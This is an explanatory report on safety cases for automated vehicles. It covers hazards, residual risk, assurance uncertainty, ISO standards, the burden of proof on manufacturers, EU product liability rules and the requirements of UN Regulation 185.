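# Safety arguments by manufacturers and operators where standards lack detail, and the uncertainty they leave

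## What is a safety assurance argument, and what does it leave uncertain?

A safety assurance argument is the reasoning that links evidence to the claim that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. A safety case is the document that sets out this reasoning with its evidence and assumptions. Engineers have long written safety cases for offshore platforms and nuclear plants, and now also write them for driverless vehicles. In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global regulations for automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A manufacturer must now use a safety case, made up of claims, arguments and evidence, to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving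 Systems* (2026). Tests with a pass mark play a smaller part. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on the safety case, the company's safety management and monitoring in service, according to the record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

Manufacturers design or build the system and put it on the market. Operators, such as a robotaxi company or a hospital, run it. Assessors examine the argument and its evidence, and regulators decide on the public's behalf how much risk is acceptable and whether the system may operate.

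### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from general safety engineering. A driverless shuttle bus that runs between a railway station and a hospital will serve as an example.

*Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines a **hazard** as a potential source of harm. For the shuttle, late braking at a pedestrian crossing is a hazard. **Risk** combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how often people are exposed, how often the hazardous event occurs and whether anyone can still avoid or limit the harm. Late braking is therefore a much greater risk at 40 km/h outside a school than at walking pace in an empty depot.

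**Residual risk** is the risk that remains after all safety measures are in place, and every product has some. For example, even if the manufacturer caps the shuttle's speed at 20 km/h and fits a second braking circuit, a child who runs out from behind a parked van may still get hurt.

An **acceptance criterion** states how much risk is acceptable. The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) gives the example of a limit of one accident per a set number of kilometres, which a manufacturer derives from traffic statistics. For the shuttle, the limit might be two injury crashes per million kilometres. A criterion can also be a comparison. In another of ISO's examples, engineers compare a lane-keeping system's unwanted pull on the steering with a gust of side wind, which drivers are known to cope with.

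Where to set the limit is partly a social question. ISO/IEC define acceptable risk, which they also call tolerable risk, as the level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. They define safety as freedom from any risk above that level, so something can be safe and still have hazards. Because the public tends to think "safe" means free of hazards, ISO/IEC advise drafters to avoid the word where they can, and to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

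A **standard**, such as ISO 21448, is a published set of requirements or guidance that a committee of experts has agreed on. It is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. ISO and IEC ask every drafting committee to decide early who will assess the risks. The committee can assess specific, known hazards itself and set requirements for the manufacturer to follow, or it can leave the manufacturer to identify and assess the hazards.

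**Conformity assessment** means checking a product, process or organisation against stated requirements, as when a laboratory measures the shuttle's stopping distance and compares it with the permitted figure. Under **type approval**, an authority must approve a model before it is sold. In Europe, for example, an authority examines the shuttle's design, and once it approves the design, the manufacturer may sell every vehicle built to it. Under **self-certification**, which the United States uses, the manufacturer itself declares that the vehicle complies. The US road-safety regulator does not approve vehicles in advance, as NHTSA's *Requirements for Manufacturers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* (2026) explains, but manufacturers are legally required to take "reasonable care" when they certify.

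### Being safe and being shown to be safe

A system is safe if its actual risk is acceptable, regardless of what anyone knows about it. Showing that it is safe requires evidence and reasoning good enough to justify believing so. So a shuttle that a talented team built in a hurry and hardly tested may be very safe, but nobody is yet justified in relying on it. Another shuttle may have a thousand pages of test results and still be dangerous because no one thought to test it against a low winter sun.

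A regulator can judge a system's actual risk only from evidence, so it may let a dangerous system onto the road or keep a safe one off it. The first mistake tends to come to light because crashes leave a record, but the second mostly does not. In a footnote to *Closing the gaps*, a report on the safety and regulation of automated driving, Burton and McDermid (2023) remark that monitoring is unlikely to reveal useful and safe behaviour that a company left out because it could not adequately assure its safety. Demanding stronger proof therefore has a drawback too, even if accident statistics don't show it.

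The same gap separates residual risk from assurance uncertainty. Residual risk is harm that may still happen. Assurance uncertainty is doubt about whether the argument, including its estimate of that harm, is right. A small example with invented figures shows how far apart they can be:

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance driven | 100 million km | 1 million km |
| Injury crashes | 100 | 1 |
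| Estimated rate per million km | 1 | 1 |
| 95% confidence interval for the rate | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.03 to 5.6 |

Both fleets have the same estimated risk, which is within the limit of two injury crashes per million kilometres. But the interval is much wider for Fleet B, because its record contains only one crash. If crashes happen independently and at a constant rate, as the intervals assume, Fleet A's record is hard to reconcile with any rate above the limit, while Fleet B's is compatible with rates from far below Fleet A's to nearly three times the limit.

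Suppose that Fleet A drove all its kilometres in a dry, flat city, with software that the manufacturer has since replaced. The interval is as narrow as before, but it describes the old software in that city, rather than the current software elsewhere. The calculation doesn't test the assumption that future driving will resemble past driving, so someone has to notice that assumption and ask whether it holds.

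For this reason Burton and McDermid define assurance uncertainty more widely than statistical error. It is a lack of knowledge about whether the argument is complete and valid. The doubt can attach to a piece of evidence, to the chain of reasoning, or to the overall claim, which may itself be the wrong thing to prove. It can also concern time, because the system, its surroundings and society's expectations all change after the argument is finished. (They keep it apart from uncertainty about what the system ought to do and about how its parts will perform, though both feed into it.)

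Residual risk and uncertainty about that risk need different remedies. A lower speed cap reduces the residual risk of both fleets but provides little information about how often Fleet B's shuttles fail to detect a pedestrian. Another fifty million kilometres of driving would provide much better evidence of that failure rate, but would not by itself make any shuttle safer. If testers discover that the shuttle fails to detect wheelchairs, its estimated risk rises even though its actual risk is unchanged, and the safety argument then rests on better knowledge.

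### Faults, and systems that work as built

The older methods of car safety deal with malfunctions. Their main standard, ISO 26262 (*Road vehicles — Functional safety*, 2018), adapts a general standard for safety-related electronics to cars. It covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems. These can result from a random hardware failure, such as a worn-out chip, or a systematic one, such as a programming error present in every copy. Engineers work out what would happen if each part failed, then add measures to prevent or contain the failure. The rigour required depends on an integrity level, from A (the least stringent) to D (the most).

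In one of ISO's examples, a system continuously compares the readings of two temperature sensors. If they differ by 5 °C or more, the system treats this as a fault and switches to a safe state. The scheme fails only if both sensors go wrong in the same way at the same time, so that the difference stays under 5 °C, and engineers know to look for possible causes of such a joint failure. This reasoning requires a right answer from which a faulty part deviates. ISO 26262 accordingly assumes that the intended function is safe and deals with departures from it.

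Machine learning undermines that assumption. A learned component gets its behaviour from training on examples. No engineer has written down what a pedestrian looks like, so there is no complete specification to check the component against. A neural network can overlook a person carrying a large umbrella even when its hardware is faultless and executes every instruction correctly. Adding a second computer with the same network would not help, since both would give the same wrong answer and comparing their outputs would not reveal the error. Burton, McDermid and colleagues (2021) point out in *Safety, Complexity, and Automated Driving* that the sensors also have physical limits, that the algorithms interpreting their data are imprecise, and that other road users react to the vehicle, which changes the scene it has to interpret next.

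Their main case is the March 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a test vehicle from Uber's self-driving division killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across the road. The software classified the pedestrian at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and it restarted its prediction of the object's path at every change. It identified an unavoidable collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had designed the system to suppress braking in that situation because they wanted to avoid braking for false alarms and assumed an attentive safety driver would step in. The safety driver was looking at a phone. The company had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking so it would not interfere with the system under test. None of these problems required a broken component, and a search for faults alone would have missed most of them.

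ISO wrote a second standard for dangers of this sort, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which it has already marked for revision. The standard covers systems that work as built but still behave dangerously, and ISO names machine learning as a technology to which this especially applies. ISO 26262 covers faults, so a manufacturer of automated vehicles needs both standards.

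The dangerous behaviour can come from a gap in the specification or from insufficient performance. The 2021 draft of ISO's standard *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* gives an example of a gap in which a system cannot handle uncommon road signs because nobody specified what it should do about them. Burton and colleagues found another in the rules for automated lane keeping as they stood in 2021. On Britain's "smart" motorways, a red X over a lane means that vehicles must not use it. The rules did not cover these signs or require the vehicle to be able to change lanes, so a car could comply and still continue down a closed lane. Performance is insufficient when the specification is adequate but a camera or an algorithm does not meet it in some circumstances.

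Either weakness can go unnoticed for years until a circumstance, called a triggering condition, exposes it. FAME's *Triggering condition* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign on a motorway for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. Often several things must coincide before anyone gets hurt. ISO describes a car that steers itself while a camera checks that the driver is paying attention. Harm requires one condition that misleads the steering, another that makes the camera's check fail, and a driver who is inattentive at that moment. Each may be rare and harmless alone, which explains why testers do not encounter the combination.

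Engineers can address known triggering conditions by improving the design or by restricting where and when the system runs. These restrictions are set in the **operational design domain**, the conditions in which a system's designers intend it to work, such as road types, speeds, weather and places. For the shuttle, this could be one four-kilometre route, in daylight, without snow, at up to 20 km/h. A safety assurance argument covers only conditions inside the domain, so a narrower domain leaves less to prove. If low sun blinds the camera on one stretch of the route, the operator can suspend the service for the hour when this happens.

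Restricting a system to a defined domain does not remove all uncertainty. The system has to detect when it is leaving that domain, and ice on a sensor can make this difficult. Defining the domain also does not produce a complete list of what may happen within it. An ordinary street in daylight can contain a fallen tree or an ambulance on the wrong side of the road. How much this matters depends on the task. Burton and McDermid expect a function that reads traffic signs and warns of speed limits to leave much less uncertainty than one that recognises pedestrians in a city. That seems right, because regulations fix the shape and colour of signs, while pedestrians' clothing and movements are not standardised.

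The remaining triggering conditions are the unknown ones. According to ASAM's *Automotive Industry Insights*, the main aim of ISO 21448 is evidence that the vehicle behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet unknown, unsafe ones. The second part is difficult to show because the manufacturer has to argue that these scenarios are rare without being able to say what they are. Burton and McDermid observe that such an argument carries considerable assurance uncertainty, which grows as systems become more complex. They also note that the standard gives no guidance on setting a numerical criterion for how few unknown triggering conditions are acceptable. The 2021 draft does contain a worked example for one narrow problem, the acceptable rate of false alarms in emergency braking. For a fully self-driving vehicle, the manufacturer has to choose the criterion and justify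 it.

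## Why does the burden of proof fall on manufacturers and operators when standards lack detail?

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. A driverless shuttle that nobody knows much about stays on the road if the regulator must show that it is dangerous, but not if the manufacturer must show that it is safe. With a detailed standard, the manufacturer only has to show that it took the listed measures, because the committee that wrote the standard has already worked out why they make the risk acceptable. When no such list fits the system, someone else has to do that reasoning, and regulators have mostly assigned it to the companies.

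### Why standards lag behind the technology

Committees write international standards by consensus, which takes years, and they keep the scope narrow because they would otherwise never finish. As a result, Burton and McDermid wrote in 2023, standards for highly automated driving are missing, unfinished or too vague to guide a manufacturer. One example is ISO 21448, which deals with systems that behave dangerously even when they work as built. ISO published a first version in 2019, the year after the Tempe crash. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, point out that it covered only driver assistance, with a remark that higher levels of automation might need additional measures. It therefore did not cover a self-driving car like the one in Tempe. ISO published the full standard in 2022. A companion document on AI in road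 vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, was still a draft in January 2023 and came out at the end of 2024.

Guidance can be lacking even when there are too many documents. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) found that standards bodies often cover the same topic twice, such as risk management, without aligning the results. They also noticed that many IT companies were entering the market without traditional manufacturers' safety experience, and recommended an introductory guide for them.

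The delay would matter less if engineers could apply an older standard to a new technique. Adler and Klaes use the example of factory machinery to explain why this fails for machine learning. Their paper came out of ExamAI, a German project on testing and auditing AI, and they discussed their proposals with people from industry, accident insurers and standards bodies. The EU's 2006 Machinery Directive requires that a fault in control software not lead to a hazardous situation. Manufacturers usually show this by following a functional safety standard such as IEC 61508.

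If a mobile robot has to stop when a worker steps into its path, engineers rate the risk of a failure to stop, and the rating determines a safety integrity level from 1 to 4. For each step of software development, tables in the standard list the measures that this level calls for, with some freedom to choose between combinations. The tables do not fit a robot that recognises workers with a neural network, because they follow the steps of writing code, whereas engineers produce a neural network by collecting data and training it on that data.

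Adler and Klaes see two obstacles to adding tables for machine learning to the standards. First, the new measures should work as well for a network as the existing ones do for code at the same level, but the standards never state how well the existing ones work. Their numerical targets apply only to random hardware failures. Second, if engineers applied those targets to networks anyway, the networks would miss the strictest by a wide margin. At level 4, a safety function may fail in one of every 10,000 to 100,000 demands. Learned models for common classification tasks misclassify between one in ten and one in a thousand cases, even after developers have taken many of the usual precautions, so they fail 10 to 10,000 times too often.

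The comparison is rough. The robot may still stop after misreading one image, since it sees the worker in many images and may have other sensors. But errors in successive images tend to occur together, so engineers cannot simply multiply the probabilities. Someone has to argue how much the extra images and sensors help in this particular robot, because that cannot be read from a general table.

Every prescriptive standard rests on an argument that products built to it are safe. That argument is usually unwritten, so an auditor can check every required document without seeing it. Adler and Klaes observe that this becomes a problem when an assumption behind the standard stops holding, such as the assumption that safety functions are simple and adapt little to the situation. They want the argument written out for each system. At the time, the committee drafting an ISO/IEC report on AI and functional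 safety was leaning towards fixed rules instead.

### Three choices for the regulator

A regulator faced with a system that no standard fits has three choices, according to Burton and McDermid:

- **Apply existing standards.** The regulator narrows the function, or the conditions in which it runs, until the standards fit. An outside assessor can then check compliance.
- **Accept equivalent measures.** The company uses its own methods and justifies them against the aims of existing standards.
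- **Prohibit the system.** Burton and McDermid admit that this may seem draconian. They know of regulators outside driving who started from this position, but see a growing move towards more flexible approaches.

Outcome-based standards state the result to be shown and leave the method to the applicant, so that equivalent measures can be accepted. They let new technology in sooner, but manufacturers and operators must supply the argument that it is safe. That argument leaves some uncertainty, which the regulator has to compensate for through deployment conditions and in-service monitoring.

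The sensible choice depends on the task. Burton and McDermid use **systematic task complexity** to mean the difficulty of completely modelling everything that matters to a function and to the situations in which it works. They name five factors to consider. The table applies these to two functions of the shuttle.

| | Reading speed-limit signs | Detecting pedestrians in a city |
|---|---|---|
| Can engineers specify safe behaviour? | Largely, because the vehicle only has to display or obey the posted limit | Only in part, because how far to slow down for someone who might step out is a matter of judgement |
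| How uncertain is the technology? | Glare, dirt and damage cause errors | The same, plus crowds, hidden people and people who react to the vehicle |
| Can investigators explain an error? | Often, by comparing the image with the sign | Less often, because the error may depend on a whole sequence of events |
| Do suitable test methods exist? | A test set can include every legal sign | No test set includes every kind of pedestrian |
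| Can the operator monitor it in service? | Yes, by comparing readings with a map | With difficulty, because a missed pedestrian may leave no record |

The concept only allows comparisons between functions. Burton and McDermid expect any future criteria to rank a function against others that engineers understand well, and they leave defining those criteria to later research.

Existing standards work well for a sign reader that only displays the speed limit to a human driver, because the driver can ignore a wrong reading and an assessor can test the device on every sign in poor light and rain. If the reader sets the speed of a driverless shuttle, mistaking a 30 for an 80 matters more, and the manufacturer would have to argue for equivalent safety measures. It could argue briefly that the shuttle compares each reading with a stored map, obeys the lower figure and never exceeds 20 km/h. This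 would leave so little risk that a ban would be hard to justify.

Pedestrian detection is much harder to fit into existing standards. The regulator might have to confine the shuttle to a fenced lane, where it moves at walking pace and stops for any object. It would then not need to recognise pedestrians, but it would be of little use in a city. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) notes a similar loss of usefulness when manufacturers limit automated driving to certain stretches of motorway and forbid overtaking.

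Accepting equivalent measures would preserve the function, but the manufacturer's argument would be long and have weak steps. In an example from *Mind the Gaps*, a network rates part of a video image as 83% likely to show a pedestrian. In the next image, which looks the same to a human, it rates the same object as 26% likely to be a person and 67% likely to be a road sign. The manufacturer has to show that the rest of the system can handle such jumps.

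Prohibiting the shuttle removes its risk but leaves the risk from the human drivers it might have replaced. Regulators must still be able to prohibit it, because if they could never refuse a weak safety argument, they could not place the burden of proof on the company.

### An older model from factories and oil platforms

British regulators began shifting this burden onto companies long before driverless cars existed. In 1972 a government committee on safety at work, led by the former coal industry chief Alfred Robens, reported that the country had too much safety law, and that hundreds of detailed regulations had led people to think of safety as the inspector's job. It said the main responsibility lay with the people who create risks and the people who work with those risks.

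Parliament turned this into the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. Employers must protect their workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable", and they largely decide how to do so. The Act also reverses the usual burden of proof in criminal trials. Once prosecutors show that an employer failed to ensure safety, the employer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

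The offshore oil industry adopted the safety case after the Piper Alpha disaster of 6 July 1988, which killed 167 people in the North Sea. Workers on the platform started a pump without knowing that another shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded, and neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil and gas towards the fire. The Scottish judge William Cullen led the public inquiry and published its report in 1990. A government inspector had visited the platform only weeks before the disaster, and Cullen considered such inspections too superficial to test how the company managed safety.

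Cullen recommended that operators submit a safety case for every installation, showing that their safety management was adequate, that they had identified and controlled the major hazards, and that people on board could shelter and escape. He saw this mainly as a way for a company to assure itself that its operations were safe, and only secondarily as a way to convince the regulator. The government introduced the scheme through regulations in 1992. Since then, operators have needed the regulator to accept their safety case for an installation in order to run it, and they remain responsible for safety after acceptance.

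### Is it right to leave the proof to the company?

A company that designs a system knows more about it than a regulator can learn from outside, and can change the design when its analysis reveals a problem. The company also creates the risk and earns money from it, so it seems fair for the company to pay for the proof. A regulator who prescribes the method takes on part of the responsibility, because if the method fails, the company can say it followed the regulator's instructions.

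Operators share the burden because a manufacturer can only argue that its product is safe for the use it intends. Adler and Klaes describe an infrared camera that detects workers by their body heat. Its supplier can show that the camera works as long as clothing does not hide the heat, but only the company operating the factory can make sure that nobody wears clothing that does.

The main objection to this model is that the party with the most to gain writes the argument and selects the evidence. People who have spent years on a system are also inclined to look for reasons why it is safe. A British review of the 2006 loss of a Nimrod military aircraft found that the safety case had been written on the assumption that the aircraft was safe. Defenders reply that assessors and regulators can challenge the argument, but how much this helps depends on the assessors. Ideally, different auditors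 would reach the same verdict on the same safety case, but the ExamAI discussions produced no objective criteria for acceptance. People with a strong background in both safety engineering and data science are extremely rare. Companies also want to protect trade secrets, and outsiders cannot find flaws in the parts of an argument that are withheld from them.

Adler and Klaes acknowledge that a checklist can be faster and cheaper. It would probably also make verdicts more consistent, but consistency is worth little if the list misses the ways the system fails.

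Another reply is that companies have good reason to be honest with themselves, because accidents do them serious harm. This may hold better in the industries the model was designed for. The Robens committee believed that employers and workers had a natural common interest in safety, and offshore workers can elect safety representatives who deal directly with the operator. Pedestrians have no such connection to a robotaxi company and must rely on the regulator before the vehicles are released and on the courts afterwards.

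### Proving a case after an accident

In court, the burden of proof usually falls on the injured person instead. Burton and colleagues examine English law, whose basic structure other common-law countries share. In a negligence claim, the victim must show that the manufacturer did not take reasonable care. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, the victim does not have to show fault but must prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people generally are entitled to expect.

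Burton and McDermid regard published standards as the lower bound of best practice, so a company that falls below them will struggle to defend itself. Compliance is generally evidence that the company was not negligent, and it makes it difficult to argue that the product was defective. But a company that complies can still lose, and a manufacturer can be liable for a product that a regulator has approved. Where no detailed standard exists, the victim has no benchmark for judging the company's conduct, and the company cannot be sure what a court will expect of it.

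Burton and colleagues describe three gaps that arise when machines make decisions. All three result from an unpredictable environment, a complex system, and the transfer of decisions from people to that system.

The **semantic gap** is the difference between what designers intend and what they manage to specify. One example is AI Clinician, a system that advises doctors on fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. It uses 48 variables to assign each patient to one of 750 states. Its designers want it to cure the patient, but they specified that it should choose actions likely to lead to higher-scoring states. Because electronic records do not capture every way the body loses fluid, the system may recommend more fluid even when any doctor at the bedside could tell that the patient already has too much.

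The **responsibility gap** concerns moral blame. People generally deserve blame only for what they could control and understand. The designers of a learned system may be unable to foresee its decision, and its users may be unable to see the reasons for it, so both can contribute to a death without deserving blame. *What's my role?* (2024) draws on responsibility research from the health sector and elsewhere, which suggests that operators who compensate for an AI system's uncertain behaviour are still blamed for outputs they did not create. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors in Arizona charged the safety driver and not Uber, but the driver had been using a phone, so the example is less clear-cut.

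The **liability gap** concerns compensation. If a hospital porter carelessly pushes a trolley into a visitor, the hospital has to pay even if it did nothing wrong, because employers are liable for their employees' negligence (vicarious liability). If a delivery robot causes the same injury, no employee has been negligent, and the robot cannot be, because it is not a legal person. The visitor must then prove that the hospital chose or maintained the robot badly, or sue the manufacturer. The manufacturer may reply that the defect arose after it supplied the robot, perhaps through learning, or that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time.

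This gap in liability can arise even when a human makes the final decision. A doctor who reasonably relies on bad advice from AI Clinician is not negligent, though a human colleague who gave the same advice might be. The UK Parliament closed the gap for automated cars in 2018 by making the vehicle's insurer liable, but that law does not cover the hospital visitor.

Burton and colleagues worry that this gives employers an incentive to replace staff with machines, even when the machines are more dangerous, because doing so can reduce their liability. They propose that the law treat the system as a person for this one purpose, so that its operator is liable in the same way as an employer. They think stronger claims against manufacturers would not be enough, because operators could still reduce their own liability by using machines. But under their proposal, courts would have to decide what counts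 as carelessness in a machine that makes mistakes no person would make and avoids many that people do.

### The EU's new rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) strengthens claims against manufacturers. It treats software as a product, and a product as defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The victim must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But once the victim has shown that the claim is plausible, the company must disclose relevant evidence on request, as far as is necessary and proportionate. Judges can protect trade secrets and require the company to present technical material in an understandable form.

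The court presumes that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule that exists to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or foreseeable use.

A further presumption covers complex technology. If the victim still faces excessive difficulty proving the defect or the causal link, but shows that it is likely, the court must presume it. The company can rebut all these presumptions.

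Suppose the shuttle hits a wheelchair user whom it failed to recognise. Whether this is an "obvious malfunction" is debatable, since every part worked as designed. A breach of a safety rule may also be hard to show. Anyone can measure a stopping distance, but a single crash hardly proves that a system is less safe than a competent and careful driver. The victim would therefore probably rely on the presumption for complex technology and search the company's files for signs of a defect.

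Those files may well include the safety case. If the manufacturer recorded a doubt about wheelchairs and released the shuttle anyway, the victim's lawyers will use that record. This could tempt companies to write down fewer doubts, but a company with sparse records would have little evidence to rebut a presumption.

A lack of detail in the rules can also deprive the manufacturer of a defence. Under the European Union Directive, a company is not liable if the defect results from complying with legal requirements, but a requirement that leaves the method open will seldom cause a defect. The company may also argue that scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, such as an unknown triggering condition. For this defence to succeed, the defect must have been undiscoverable throughout the period in which the manufacturer controls the product, and a manufacturer that can still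 supply software updates has control. The defence may therefore fail if a triggering condition becomes discoverable two years after release. Member states may also exclude this defence in some circumstances. The manufacturer is also liable for defects that result from missing safety updates.

The Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 directive. The original text said 9 December, which would have left products launched that day under neither directive, so the EU corrected it in May 2026. Member states have until 9 December to put national laws into force, and some are late. By August, only Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had adopted theirs (LexBlog, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, 2025, since updated). The German parliament passed its law in October (press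 release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). The Austrian government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Until a state passes its law, victims there generally cannot invoke the Directive directly against a company.

National versions may also differ. CMS's *Transposition Time* explains that the draft a Swedish inquiry published in October 2025 includes the presumptions but omits the articles on disclosure, because other Swedish laws already cover disclosure. The European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, wants the European Commission to clarify how courts should apply the presumptions, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU’s New Product Liability Directive*. CMS's *Transposition Time Updates* notes that Northern Ireland must also implement the Directive. The 1987 Act continues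 to apply in the rest of the United Kingdom.

The Directive changes less for operators. A robotaxi company that builds vehicles for its own use counts as a manufacturer, as does a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it into service. A hospital that only buys and runs a system does not count as one, so the incentive that Burton and colleagues criticise largely remains. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, parts of which are not yet in force.

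## What do current rules require manufacturers and operators to show?

The UN's forum for vehicle standards adopted two sets of rules on automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). They are similar in substance but belong to different treaties. UN Regulation 185 comes under a 1958 agreement based on type approval, which lets countries recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 comes under a 1998 agreement that also includes countries with other systems, such as the United States.

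Both apply to vehicles that do all the driving in at least some conditions. This includes vehicles with Level 3 systems, which can drive themselves on a motorway, for example, but need a person to take over when asked. Driver assistance such as adaptive cruise control stays under separate rules, as Inside Global Tech notes.

After the forum's vote, Regulation 185 still had to go through a six-month objection period, which began on 30 July 2026 when the United Nations (2026) notified the member countries of the 1958 agreement. Unless more than one-fifth of them object, the regulation will count as adopted and take effect on the same day, at the end of January 2027. It will not bind countries that object or give notice that they will not apply it from that date.

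Each member of the 1998 agreement is expected to start its own process for putting some or all of the global technical regulation into national law, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a request for public comments on the draft. A country that concludes it cannot do so tells the forum why. As of early December 2026, therefore, neither text binds manufacturers except in countries that have already written it into their own rules.

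### What Regulation 185 asks for

The regulation mainly requires the system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a British consultation on the department's own safety principles, quotes this requirement. It begins "as a general concept", and no crash rate follows it. Manufacturers must instead use their safety management system, testing, safety case and in-service monitoring to demonstrate that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

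The **safety management system** is the company's set of processes for finding and controlling risks, from design to the end of the vehicle's life. Auditors examine it because an approval based only on today's software would say little about next year's. The draft guidance on the regulation lists what an authority checks in the company's safety policy, as GlobalAutoRegs records:

- principles and objectives
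- recognition of the risks of automated driving throughout the life cycle
- organisational structure and governance
- evidence of commitment to safety
- ways of engaging staff in a culture of safety

An authority can check that a policy covers these topics more easily than it can check that anyone acts on it. One draft of the guidance expected companies to actively develop and maintain competence through structured training, and to have effective channels of communication. A proposal to streamline the text would have the authority check whether training plans and communication channels exist, and would drop the word "effective". Auditors are more likely to agree on whether a plan exists than on whether it works, but a company could have every plan on the list and still release software that its own engineers distrust.

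**Test environments** include simulation, test tracks and public roads, and the manufacturer has to show that the results from each are credible. This matters most for simulation. A manufacturer can simulate a child running out from behind a parked van ten thousand times, varying the speed, clothing and light, but the results are of little use if the simulated camera detects more than the real one. UN News describes the credibility criteria as strict. To meet them, the manufacturer of the shuttle could run the same braking manoeuvre on a track and in simulation and compare the stopping distances. A close match would support the simulation of the brakes, but the simulation of low sun on the camera would need a separate comparison.

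The **safety case** brings the evidence together and must show that the system can safely perform the whole driving task. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the parallel requirement in the global technical regulation in the same way. The guidance divides driving into nominal, critical and failure situations. For the shuttle, a nominal situation is a pedestrian waiting at a crossing, a critical one is a child running into the road, and a failure situation is the loss of a camera in traffic. For each, the manufacturer has to state what the shuttle will do, why that is safe enough and what evidence supports the claim.

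The approval authority, or a technical service working for it, then assesses all this and carries out confirmatory tests. In an April 2026 proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the European Commission explained how an assessor might choose the tests. The choice depends on the automated feature, its operational design domain and the scenarios in the safety case. The assessor may also consider the system description and the manufacturer's specific claims, and may run some tests in simulation.

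This method is better for checking whether the manufacturer's claims are true than for finding what the manufacturer forgot. If the shuttle's safety case has no scenario with a wheelchair, an assessor who works from it may not test one either. The assessor would have to think of wheelchairs independently, by asking who uses a route between a station and a hospital.

The authority's judgement matters beyond its own country, because other members recognise its approval. At a meeting in January 2026, Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the competencies of approval authorities also applied to authorities that receive an approval from abroad. The British representative replied that it applied only to those that grant one, according to GlobalAutoRegs. That makes sense if the receiving country does not repeat the assessment. But one lenient authority could then get a weak safety case accepted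 in many countries, and other authorities would find the leniency hard to prove because there are few fixed pass marks.

Sections 6 and 7 of the regulation contain the requirements, and section 8 describes how authorities assess them. A British paper of 30 September 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, reports that some requirements have no specific provision for assessment and that some assessment provisions have no corresponding requirement. The paper presents the options of aligning section 8 with the rest, simplifying it, merging it into other sections or removing it. Until the drafters settle this, a manufacturer may have to meet a requirement without knowing how the authority will check it.

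### Results without thresholds

Older rules for automated driving already mixed two kinds of requirement. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) distinguishes them with examples from the UN rules on automated lane keeping. For some, engineers can set up test cases and compare each result with a reference to determine whether the system passes or fails. Others are "soft", meaning that the rules provide no strict metric and do not specify how to evaluate compliance. For these, the manufacturer has to show how the system responds in the relevant scenarios and support its argument with quantified evidence.

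The standard of a competent and careful driver is the most important soft requirement in Regulation 185. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed passage for the guidance that leaves it to manufacturers to explain how they determine and apply this standard. They may compare the system with a model of a reference driver, describe how a good driver behaves and show that the system behaves that way, or combine approaches. No approach would be presumed better than the others. If manufacturers use data on human drivers, they have to select and interpret it appropriately.

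A calculation with invented figures shows how much can depend on that choice. The shuttle is travelling at 20 km/h, or 5.6 metres per second, when a child steps out 7 metres ahead. A driver with a reaction time *t* who then brakes at 5 m/s² needs this distance to stop:

*d* = *vt* + *v*² / 2*a* = 5.6*t* + 3.1 metres

A reference driver who reacts in one second needs about 8.6 metres to stop and hits the child. One who reacts in half a second needs about 5.9 metres and stops in time. Suppose the shuttle reacts in 0.8 seconds, so it needs about 7.5 metres and also hits the child. It has done better than a competent human could if the slower driver is the benchmark, but it has failed if the faster driver is. Both reaction times could be defended, and neither model accounts for the possibility that a very careful driver would have slowed down before reaching the parked van.

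Another example is the transfer of control to a human. The regulation requires a person to be "suitably engaged" before the system gives up control. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, proposed clarifying this term for the drafting group's October 2026 meeting. The person would have to be in a physical position to operate the controls and have responded appropriately to the transfer. The system could accept the person looking at several areas relevant to driving, not just one. The proposers also pointed out that the text does not clearly define when a handover started by the system begins. A manufacturer that counts the advance warning as the beginning could report a much longer handover than one that does not, even though the driver's experience is identical.

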